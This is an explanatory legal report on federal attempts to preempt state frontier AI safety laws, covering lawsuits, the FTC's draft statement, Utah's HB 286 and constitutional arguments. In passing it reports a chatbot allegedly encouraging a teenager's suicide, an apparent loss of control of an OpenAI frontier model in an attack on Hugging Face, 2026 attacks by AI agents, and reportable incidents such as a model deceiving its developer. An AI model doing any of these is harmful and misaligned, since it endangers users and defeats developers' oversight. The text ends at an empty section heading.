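| Justice Department: challenge state AI laws in court | The attorney general's existing power to sue | 10 January 2026, to set up a task force | Suit over Colorado's AI Act, with no ruling before the state replaced it |
| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state laws | A statute on its communications policy work | 11 March 2026 | No confirmed publication |
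| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states with listed laws | The broadband program's own statute | 11 March 2026, for a policy notice | Depends on the list |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a federal disclosure standard | None cited | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law displaces state rules on AI outputs | The FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July, not final |

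### Lawsuits and the list

Under the order, the sole job of the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The task force needs a basis in the Constitution or federal law, because courts do not strike down state laws for conflicting with a president's policy. The order suggests existing federal regulations as a basis, but no binding federal rules cover the same subject as the frontier laws, which leaves mainly the dormant Commerce Clause.

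The Commerce Department had to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter their truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Commerce would probably list the frontier laws for their disclosure rules, since they make companies publish a good deal of information but do not dictate a model's answers. Axios expected California's and New York's laws to be the first targets (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026).

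Commerce had still not published the list on 6 March, five days before the deadline. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) named the order, a legislative framework from March and the FTC's proposal as the main federal attempts to override state laws. It did not mention a list from Commerce. Without that list, the broadband condition applies to no states and the countdown to the FCC's deadline does not start.

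### The broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment Program pays for high-speed internet networks in places that lack them. The administration reduced the cost of building these networks, which left part of the money unspent. Under the order, a state with a listed AI law would lose its share of the money left for purposes other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

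That qualification could limit the threat considerably. Congress created the program in 2021 to extend internet access, and a state could argue that Commerce may not add a condition about AI laws that Congress never mentioned. Trump seems to have expected this argument, because he told Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws endanger the broadband program. The connection is weak for a law like SB 53, which regulates a few developers' safety documents and has no obvious effect on laying cable in rural California.

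The order also directs all federal agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state with an existing AI law could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it during the grant period. If California made that promise about SB 53, its attorney general could not seek penalties for those years. Safety staff could presumably still sue over retaliation, because they bring those cases themselves.

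### A federal disclosure standard

The FCC's task could be the most serious threat to the frontier laws, since those laws mostly require reporting and disclosure. A binding federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. But the FCC regulates communications such as telephone service and broadcasting, and it is hard to see how that work extends to a company's tests of an AI model.

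In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, opposed the FCC in comments filed in a separate proceeding about barriers to building networks. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) describes that proceeding as an attempt to preempt state AI policy.

### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a draft policy statement, more than three months after the order's deadline. The draft relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to aim for accuracy, so a company that secretly steers its system toward an ideological goal deceives them. It argues that a state law compelling such steering would force the company to break federal law, and would be "impliedly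 preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

Suppose a state required a hiring tool's maker to adjust the tool's scores so that two groups of applicants got similar results. Under the FTC's theory, the maker would be deceiving an employer who expected unadjusted scores. The FTC's own example was Colorado's AI Act, which banned "algorithmic discrimination", but Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks earlier.

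The draft also offers companies a way to comply, which weakens the argument for preemption. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing clearly and repeatedly that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users expect. The maker of the hiring tool could then obey both laws by adjusting the scores as the state required and telling employers that it had done so.

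Critics challenged the FTC's authority. EPIC objected that only Congress can displace these laws and that obeying a state law does not deceive consumers. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, had argued in March, before the draft appeared, that the text of Section 5 preempts no state law, and that state consumer protection laws stand unless a company cannot obey both state and federal law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that a vague policy would let officials pressure companies informally.

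The critics appear to be right that the statement cannot preempt state law by itself. A policy statement announces how an agency plans to use its powers, and it does not bind courts or states. The FTC could still sue a company under Section 5, and a court that agreed with its reading might hold that the FTC Act itself preempts a conflicting state law. EPIC also worries that companies will stop complying with state laws for fear of such a suit, which could happen whether or not the FTC's theory is sound.

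Even if courts accepted the theory, it would barely affect the frontier laws, which do not regulate what a model should answer. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has much the same aim as Section 5. The draft was still a proposal on 29 November.

### Utah's HB 286

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. He often cited the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide and whose family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to Utah Public Radio (2026), Fiefia told the House that the chatbot's developer had rushed its release to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols.

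The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), in the version the House committee approved, closely followed SB 53. It used the same compute threshold and revenue test, except that exactly 10^26 operations and exactly $500 million in revenue would also have met them. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow a *public safety plan* covering the same ten topics as California's framework. They would also have had to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and critical incidents that put life in imminent danger to the police or another safety agency within 24 hours.

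| | California's SB 53 | Utah's HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Child protection plan | No | Yes, for large frontier developers with popular chatbots |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Reportable in itself |
| Loss of control that hurts nobody | Generally not reportable | Reportable if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Who must report incidents | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
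| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Employees with whistleblower protection | Those responsible for safety risks | All |

Utah's list of incidents might well have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The state would have had to show that OpenAI lost control of a frontier model and that this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. It would not have had to show that anyone was injured or that the model had deceived its developer.

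#### Children and chatbots

The *child protection plan* would have applied to a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to be used by minors. The developer would have had to explain how it assessed and reduced the risk of a chatbot causing a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. It would also have had to report as an incident any chatbot behavior that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing such harm if a person did it.

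These duties did not depend on the size of the model behind the chatbot. A large frontier developer would have needed a plan even for a homework helper that ran on a small model. But a start-up that had never trained a frontier model would have had no duties, even if millions of children used its chatbot. The compute threshold suited the bill's rules on catastrophic risk much better than its rules on children.

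#### Whistleblower suits

HB 286 would have let an employee report the company in writing to the state office if the employee reasonably believed that it had broken the act's safety rules or was endangering the public or a child. The bill would have barred the company from retaliating against that employee or anyone who used its internal reporting process. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees.

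The bill would have protected more employees than SB 53 does, but it would have made their cases harder to win. The employee would have had to prove that the company acted because of the report, whereas California puts more of the burden of proof on the company. A Utah employee would also have risked paying the employer's legal fees if the suit had no reasonable basis.

### The letter and the bill's defeat

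A House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on 27 January, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 5 February the full House *circled* it, meaning members set it aside without a vote but kept it on the calendar. House Majority Leader Casey Snider, a Republican, made the motion.

A week later, on 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, and called the bill "unfixable", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The letter gave no legal reason. White House officials had also urged Fiefia in several conversations to drop the bill, and a source told Axios that the officials had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

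The House never returned to the bill. PRIA's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, shows that the House sent it back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and on 6 March moved it to the file of bills that did not pass. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but BillTrack50 also records that it ended in the House file.

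#### How far the letter explains the outcome

The letter could not have caused the House's first decision to set the bill aside, which came a week earlier. Utah Public Radio reverses the two events, which makes the letter seem more decisive than it was. The earlier conversations could have influenced the House, though. Axios reports that they began around the start of February, so Republican leaders may already have known that the White House objected.

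The letter probably helped defeat the bill after it had been paused. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported HB 286, told Axios that the letter had created enough "confusion and conflicting opinions" to doom it. Supporters have a reason to blame Washington, but House Speaker Mike Schultz also pointed to the administration's concerns. He said he could understand them when a state writes rules that affect national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*).

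Another of Fiefia's bills, on companion chatbots, which simulate relationships, passed the House that same month and offers a rough comparison. The White House letter did not concern that bill, which also differed from HB 286 in regulating how companies offer a product rather than how they develop AI models. Republican leaders said they were wary of state rules on AI development because companies might move abroad, so their own doubts may explain some of the difference in the two bills' outcomes.

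Schultz's concern about national security had some basis in the text of HB 286. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, but HB 286 had no such exception, so a company might have had to report an incident in a classified system to Utah. Utah could easily have fixed this by adding California's clause. The White House's reported refusal to suggest any changes indicates that it objected to the state regulating frontier developers at all.

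That refusal surprised some supporters, because Trump had promised to protect children and had listed child safety among the subjects he would leave to the states. The promise was narrower than KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) suggests. The order's child safety exception limits only what the administration may ask Congress to preempt. It does not stop officials from opposing a state bill or suing over a state law. HB 286 also combined child safety with rules on catastrophic risk, so opposition to one part could defeat both.

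#### Pressure within one party

The White House had no legal power over a Utah bill, but its letter seems to have had more effect than most of the order's formal tools. The pressure worked best on fellow Republicans. In Florida, House Speaker Daniel Perez said he shared the White House's view and would not bring up an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported. Democratic governors in New York and Illinois signed their states' frontier AI laws despite the order.

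Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in March to complain about officials pressuring Utah and other states. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a state Senate primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so opposing the White House evidently did not end his career. The result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, since they may have chosen him for other reasons.

Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the 2027 session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Fiefia now says the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is awkward because he sponsored a state bill about such risks. He can reasonably reply that states have stepped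 in only because Congress has not acted.

### Fifty sets of rules and a race with China

In the order, Trump mainly complains that companies could face 50 different sets of rules, which would be hardest on start-ups. He also argues that states impermissibly regulate beyond their borders and that heavy regulation could make the United States lose a race with its "adversaries", of which China is the most important in AI.

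The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of rules for a handful of frontier developers.

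The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example at a panel with Fiefia on 1 December. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. Such conflicts are a good argument for a national standard.

The frontier laws conflict much less, because they share most of their definitions and a company can meet every incident deadline by reporting within the shortest one. They also impose few requirements on start-ups. The differences between them could still grow, since each legislature can amend its law separately, and Utah's HB 286 would have added another list of incidents to report.

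State officials reply that differing laws let Congress learn what works. They also point out that Congress has passed no standard to replace the state laws. EPIC adds that most state AI bills never pass and that most American AI companies are still based in California despite its many AI laws.

The argument about China is stronger against rules that delay training or release than against rules that require companies to publish documents. Utah Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, accepted part of this argument in February. He distinguished companies developing models in competition with China from companies selling sexualized chatbots to children in his state, and said he would regulate the latter. By September, he was asking Congress for a national framework with mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*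 (Gehrke, 2026) reports that Trump was then calling concerns about AI a "HOAX".

Montana moved closer to the administration's position with its Right to Compute Act of 2025, which protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. State and local governments may restrict that right only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A state rule barring a company from training a large model would have to meet this test, but a duty to publish a safety plan might not count as a restriction. The act also requires risk management policies for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. A later Montana legislature could amend the act.

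### Voluntary reviews and the September accord

The administration's own steps on frontier models depend on companies' cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 provides for voluntary federal reviews of advanced models. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

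Neither arrangement preempts state law, because a company's promise to the president is not a federal law. New York could still penalize a developer that honored the accord but reported an incident to the state a week late.

The state laws do, however, leave some room for federal standards to replace their requirements. If the voluntary reviews produced a strict enough reporting standard, California could accept it in place of its own incident-reporting rules. Illinois expects a federal substitute to require audits, and the accord's promise of an outside auditor probably falls short because the promise is unenforceable.

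SB 53's exception for federal contracts might go further. If a company agreed to a federal review under a contract that made the results secret, it might not have to publish those results in California. It would still have to publish its framework and report on its other tests.

The accord could also increase a company's legal risk under state law. If a large developer announced that it had the promised controls against catastrophic risk when it did not, California could seek a penalty under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

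## Court challenges to state AI laws

As long as no federal statute displaces state AI laws, challengers have to rely mainly on the Constitution. The arguments that could matter most against frontier laws are that a state is regulating business beyond its borders and that it is forcing companies to speak.

As of 4 December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has brought the closest cases. It has sued over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, a California law on training data and a Minnesota law on fake nude images. No court has yet held a law unconstitutional in any of these suits.

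### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in outcome between protected groups. They also had to disclose how they managed the risk of such discrimination. The attorney general could seek $20,000 per violation.

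xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes four constitutional arguments:

- *Free speech*: the act would force xAI to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to suit the state's views, and to make disclosures about bias.
- *Interstate commerce*: the act applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, even if companies built and used the system elsewhere.
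- *Vagueness*: terms such as "high-risk" and "historical discrimination" were too unclear to follow.
- *Equal protection*: the act exempted differences in treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

xAI's commerce argument was weak because the company acknowledged that it does business in Colorado and has many registered users there, though it has no office in the state. The speech argument was more serious, since a developer might have had to retrain a model to comply. Colorado could have replied that it was regulating decisions about jobs and loans, whatever opinions Grok expressed.

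The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. LawFuel (2026) describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued equal protection rather than the dormant Commerce Clause, an obvious ground for such a challenge. It objected that Colorado made companies prevent unintentional racial and other disparities while permitting some discrimination in favor of diversity. That argument does not apply to the frontier laws, which do not classify anyone by race or sex. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues) still suggests that the department's move could encourage challenges to other state AI laws.

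#### A pause and a new law

On 27 April, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the act until the court ruled on a request for an injunction that xAI had yet to file. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department had jointly requested the pause because legislators might soon replace the act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes the order as blocking the state from enforcing the act, but the judge did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

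The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes the new law as narrower and focused on automated decisions with important consequences for people.

The lawsuit probably added urgency, but the state had other reasons to act. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and Weiser had called it "really problematic" in 2025. A working group convened by the governor had published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued.

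According to National Law Review, the order gave xAI 28 days from the adoption of new rules or replacement legislation to seek an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. That period ended on 11 June, counted from the signing of the new law. It is unclear whether xAI sought an injunction. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law removes many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may make some or all of its claims *moot*, leaving a court nothing to decide. The case therefore provides no ruling on any of the four arguments.

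### California's training-data law

AB 2013 is more like the frontier laws because it mainly requires disclosure. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown that it was likely to win. The trade secret argument failed at this stage because it was too abstract, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. To win it, xAI would have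 to show that particular information it must publish is valuable because competitors do not know it.

The judge also held that xAI had *standing*, a sufficient stake to bring the case. California had not tried to punish the company, but its refusal to rule out enforcement was enough. A frontier developer could probably challenge SB 53 on the same basis without breaking the law first.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The judges heard the case on 18 November and appeared skeptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Questions at a hearing are an unreliable guide to a decision, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

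### Why the frontier laws remain unchallenged

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the New York and Illinois laws, so it would be awkward for either company to challenge them in court. xAI is less constrained. It is willing to sue states, and Grok 3 puts it above the compute threshold, but it may prefer to wait for the Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 2013.

Delay can hurt a developer's request for a preliminary injunction, as it did xAI's in Minnesota. The company sued on 27 July over a ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people, nearly three months after the governor signed it and five days before it took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the judge refused the injunction on 4 September, mainly because of the delay, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim. xAI appealed the same day. A developer that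 sued over New York's law in mid-December would be doing so almost nine months after Governor Hochul signed the amendments. It could still win the case, but it would have trouble convincing a judge that it needed emergency relief.

### Regulating across state lines

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a court would consider whether a frontier AI law favors local businesses, whether it regulates conduct with no connection to the state, and whether it burdens interstate commerce too heavily. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court's decision on California's pork law, is the leading recent authority on all three points.

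#### Discrimination

A law that favors in-state businesses over out-of-state competitors is almost always invalid. To defend one, the state has to show that it had no other way to achieve a legitimate purpose. SB 53 imposes the same duties on a developer in Seattle as on one in San Francisco, and since most of the largest developers are in California, California is mostly regulating its own companies.

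New York is slightly more exposed to a discrimination claim because it exempts local universities. An out-of-state university that trained a frontier model would have a good argument, but a commercial developer's would be weaker because the Supreme Court looks for discrimination between similar entities, and a company that sells chatbots is not very similar to a university laboratory. A court could also remove the local preference without striking down the rest of the act.

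#### Conduct outside the state

The pork producers wanted an almost automatic rule against state laws that in practice control business in other states. All nine justices rejected this rule because many ordinary state laws influence what companies do elsewhere.

The decision left room for a narrower objection to laws that directly regulate transactions outside a state between people with no connection to it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, distinguished an older case about such a law. New York's act largely avoids this objection because it requires a link to the state. SB 53 has no such requirement, so, read literally, it covers a Texas company that trains a model in Texas and lets only Texans use it. That company would have a strong case, but California's courts might never reach the constitutional issue because they presume that the legislature does not mean to regulate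 conduct outside the state.

In *Ross*, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's pork law even though the state buys nearly all its pork from other states. The R Street Institute's argument that AI is far more interstate than older products therefore does not distinguish state AI laws from the pork law.

#### Excessive burden

A law that treats everyone alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, Arizona ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its fruit in the state so that the fruit would carry Arizona's name. The grower already had a packing plant just across the border in California and would have had to spend $200,000 on a new one. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

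In *Ross*, the justices disagreed about this test. The producers lost 5 to 4, but the five justices in the majority did not all rely on the same reason.

| Justices | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Could courts weigh it against the law's benefits? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Producers lose |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Producers lose |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Producers lose |
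| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | The case continues |

Five justices thus thought the burden was substantial enough to consider, and six thought courts could weigh it against the law's benefits. A challenger to a frontier law could try to combine those views. Justice Barrett objected that nobody can weigh money against a moral interest in how farmers treat pigs. She might be more willing to apply the test to the frontier laws, because they aim to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts compare with costs more often.

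Under this test, the frontier laws impose a fairly light burden and leave companies free to decide how to build their models. The states' weak point is their evidence of benefits. In 1981, the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's limit on truck length after evidence showed that the limit did little for safety and made trucking companies send longer trucks around the state. California would have to explain how publishing a framework reduces the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. It could point to the 2026 attacks by AI agents as evidence of the danger, though the attacks are weaker evidence that frameworks help.

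xAI and the Trump administration also object to the combined burden of many state laws. A court normally judges only the law in front of it. It would take the objection more seriously if two states made conflicting demands, for example if one required a developer to keep certain training records and another required it to destroy them. The present frontier laws do not conflict in this way.

#### A model trained in Texas and sold in New York

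Suppose a company headquartered in San Francisco, with $2 billion in revenue, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations at a data center in Texas and sells subscriptions to New Yorkers. In 2027, New York seeks a $1 million penalty because the company's framework does not explain how it tests for catastrophic risk.

The company would argue that New York is regulating tests that took place in Texas and California. It would probably lose:

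- A developer in Manhattan would have the same duty, so there is no discrimination.
- The company chose to sell the model in New York, so it has a clear connection to the state.
- California already requires nearly the same document, so New York's law adds little to the company's costs.

Even if the company kept the model out of New York entirely, California could still regulate the company, because its headquarters are there and its staff presumably write the framework there.

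The company would have a much better case if New York ordered it to stop the training run in Texas until a state official approved its tests, because the order would directly control conduct in another state before any sale. New York could try to get the same result by banning sales of models that had not passed the tests, as California banned the sale of certain pork. *Ross* would make that ban easier to defend, but the burden would be far heavier than publishing a document, so the justices' disagreement over *Pike* would matter a great deal.

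### Compelled speech

The First Amendment generally protects a company from having to say things as well as from having to stay silent. How well a disclosure law survives depends mostly on how strictly the court examines it:

- *Rational basis*: the state needs a reasonable justification. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test of this kind when it let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might owe court costs. The test covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's goods or services, if the duty is not unduly burdensome.
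- *Intermediate scrutiny*: the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must fit it reasonably well.
- *Strict scrutiny*: the state needs a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means. Few laws survive.

In the AB 2013 case, xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, while California wants rational basis review. The lower court applied intermediate scrutiny, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Transformer warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says protections of this kind reduce the risk of such claims.

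#### Content moderation and climate reports

Frontier developers would rely heavily on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2024. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. X argued that this forced it to take positions on controversial subjects. The court found the requirements probably unconstitutional, and California later agreed not to enforce them.

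A decision from 9 November 2026 is closer still to the frontier laws. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, businesses challenged two California laws on climate disclosure. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes how the court, by 2 to 1, separated the kinds of information involved:

- Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys are facts about its business. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and let this requirement stand.
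- Emissions by independent suppliers and customers are too remote from the company's own business. The court applied strict scrutiny and found this requirement probably unconstitutional.
- Reports on the financial risks a company faces from climate change require predictive and subjective judgments. This requirement also probably failed strict scrutiny.

The last of these counts against the frontier laws, because a developer's assessment of whether its model could help kill 50 people is also a prediction and requires considerable judgment. California could answer that a developer is describing its own product, but the climate risk reports also concerned a company's own business, and that did not protect the reporting requirement.

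California has a better answer, because its interest in preventing mass deaths is more compelling than an interest in informing investors. It could add that SB 53 covers very few companies and does not tell them what their assessments must conclude. A developer would reply that the state could protect the public by less restrictive means, such as reading the assessments in confidence.

The decision is preliminary, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still change it. It also does not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which could rule differently on nearly identical duties.

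#### Which duties are most exposed

The table gives a rough assessment, based on how much each duty resembles the requirements in these cases.

| Duty | What the company must provide | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Facts such as the release date and supported languages | Low |
| Incident report to the state | The date and a description of an event | Low |
| Independent audit in Illinois | Records for the auditor, and a published report | Low to moderate |
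| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | The company's judgment, sent only to the state | Moderate |
| Public framework | The company's safety policies and danger thresholds | Moderate |
| Public summary of catastrophic risk assessments | The company's judgment about future harm | High |

Much of a public framework is factual, such as a statement that two outside laboratories test each model. The law also requires the company to explain how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which is more like asking the social media company X to define extremism. A company that does not believe in catastrophic risk from AI could object that it has to write as though the danger were real. The state could reply that the company may explain its doubts in the framework.

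Confidential reports are also compelled speech, although they seem safer because the company does not have to take a position in public. The internal-use summaries require the same kind of judgment as the published assessments.

An audit mostly requires a company to open its records to an outsider, which courts are likely to treat as regulation of conduct. The publication requirement is harder for Illinois to defend, because it makes a company publish criticism it may disagree with. The state can point out that public companies have long had to publish their auditors' opinions. An audit that only checks whether a company kept its promises also involves fewer contested judgments than one that rates a model's danger.

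SB 53's ban on misleading statements is probably the safest provision in most cases, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But a penalty would be hard to defend if, for example, a chief executive wrote in a newspaper that fears of AI catastrophe were absurd, because that would be part of a public debate.

None of the frontier laws specifies how a model must answer questions, so xAI's complaint about Colorado reshaping Grok would not help much in a challenge to them. A company might need to change a model's answers to meet a commitment in its framework, but it would have chosen that commitment itself.

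#### How much freedom states should have

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require companies to disclose accurate and useful information about commercial products. Although the institute exists to defend free speech, its brief in the AB 2013 case supports the state. The institute reasons that AI companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work, so a disclosure law adds to what the public can know and discuss.

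Judge Bennett gave the main reply in his partial dissent in the climate case. He would have blocked even the reports on a company's own emissions, because information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. Without some such limit, a state could demand a company's views on almost any subject by claiming that customers were interested. But a test as strict as his could endanger many familiar disclosure rules, so courts have reason to look for a middle ground. The majority did so by separating facts from predictions. That distinction is workable for emissions, but an AI safety test often produces both a measurement and a judgment about what it means, and the public may need the judgment most.

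Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that separately sued OpenAI, supports California in the AB 2013 case. He told Transformer that transparency is the minimum requirement for governing AI. He also pointed to the cost of defending these laws, which could discourage states even if they usually won.

### Foreign affairs and national security

The Constitution gives the federal government control of foreign relations, and courts have occasionally struck down state laws that interfered with that control. In 2003, the Supreme Court overturned a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Nazi era. The law undermined President Clinton's agreement with Germany to handle claims on those policies through a voluntary international process. This is probably the best precedent for challenging the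 frontier AI laws, because the Court relied on a president's foreign policy to block a state disclosure law that no federal statute expressly preempted.

The comparison fails because Trump's December order announces a domestic policy rather than carrying out an agreement with another country. The Supreme Court also held in 2008 that President George W. Bush could not make Texas reopen a criminal case by memorandum, even though he was trying to comply with an international court's judgment. A general wish to beat China in AI is a weaker basis for overriding state law than an international agreement or an international court's judgment.

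In 2012, the Ninth Circuit went further than the Supreme Court had by striking down a California law that helped victims of the Armenian genocide sue insurers, even though the law conflicted with no formal federal policy. The court thought California was really making a statement about foreign history. SB 53, by contrast, names no country, treats foreign and American developers alike, and protects public safety, which is a traditional job of the states.

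Companies have a stronger national security argument against applying a state law in a particular case than against the law as a whole. If a federal agency classified the results of a test, federal law would forbid the developer to publish them, and a state could not punish the developer for complying. SB 53 already allows redactions for national security and does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. The argument against a whole law would become much stronger if the United States signed an agreement with other countries that required AI incident reports to stay secret, because a state's demand for the same information could then disrupt the agreement.

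## Bills in Congress to override state frontier AI laws

Congress could end most of these disputes by passing a statute that specifies which state AI laws remain in force. Lawmakers have tried several times since 2025, each time targeting a narrower set of laws, but none of their proposals has passed. The most developed proposal, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would replace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws with federal duties, some of them stricter.

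| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | New duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws in general | Ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | Frameworks, incident reports and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No limit | Similar duties in three tiers |
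| Revision outlined in November 2026 | Less protective laws | Text not released | Similar duties, with wider incident reporting |

### The moratorium and the White House framework

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the large tax and spending bill of 2025. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. No governor had yet signed any of the three frontier laws, so the moratorium could have blocked them all before they took effect. The vote showed that almost no senator would support a long moratorium on state rules with no federal rules to replace them. It is weaker evidence of how senators would vote on a narrower bill that included federal requirements.

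Supporters then turned to the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt failed too.

In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal force of its own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that also backs preemption of state AI laws, welcomed it but warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast. The privacy group EPIC thought it protected people too little.

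### The Great American AI Act

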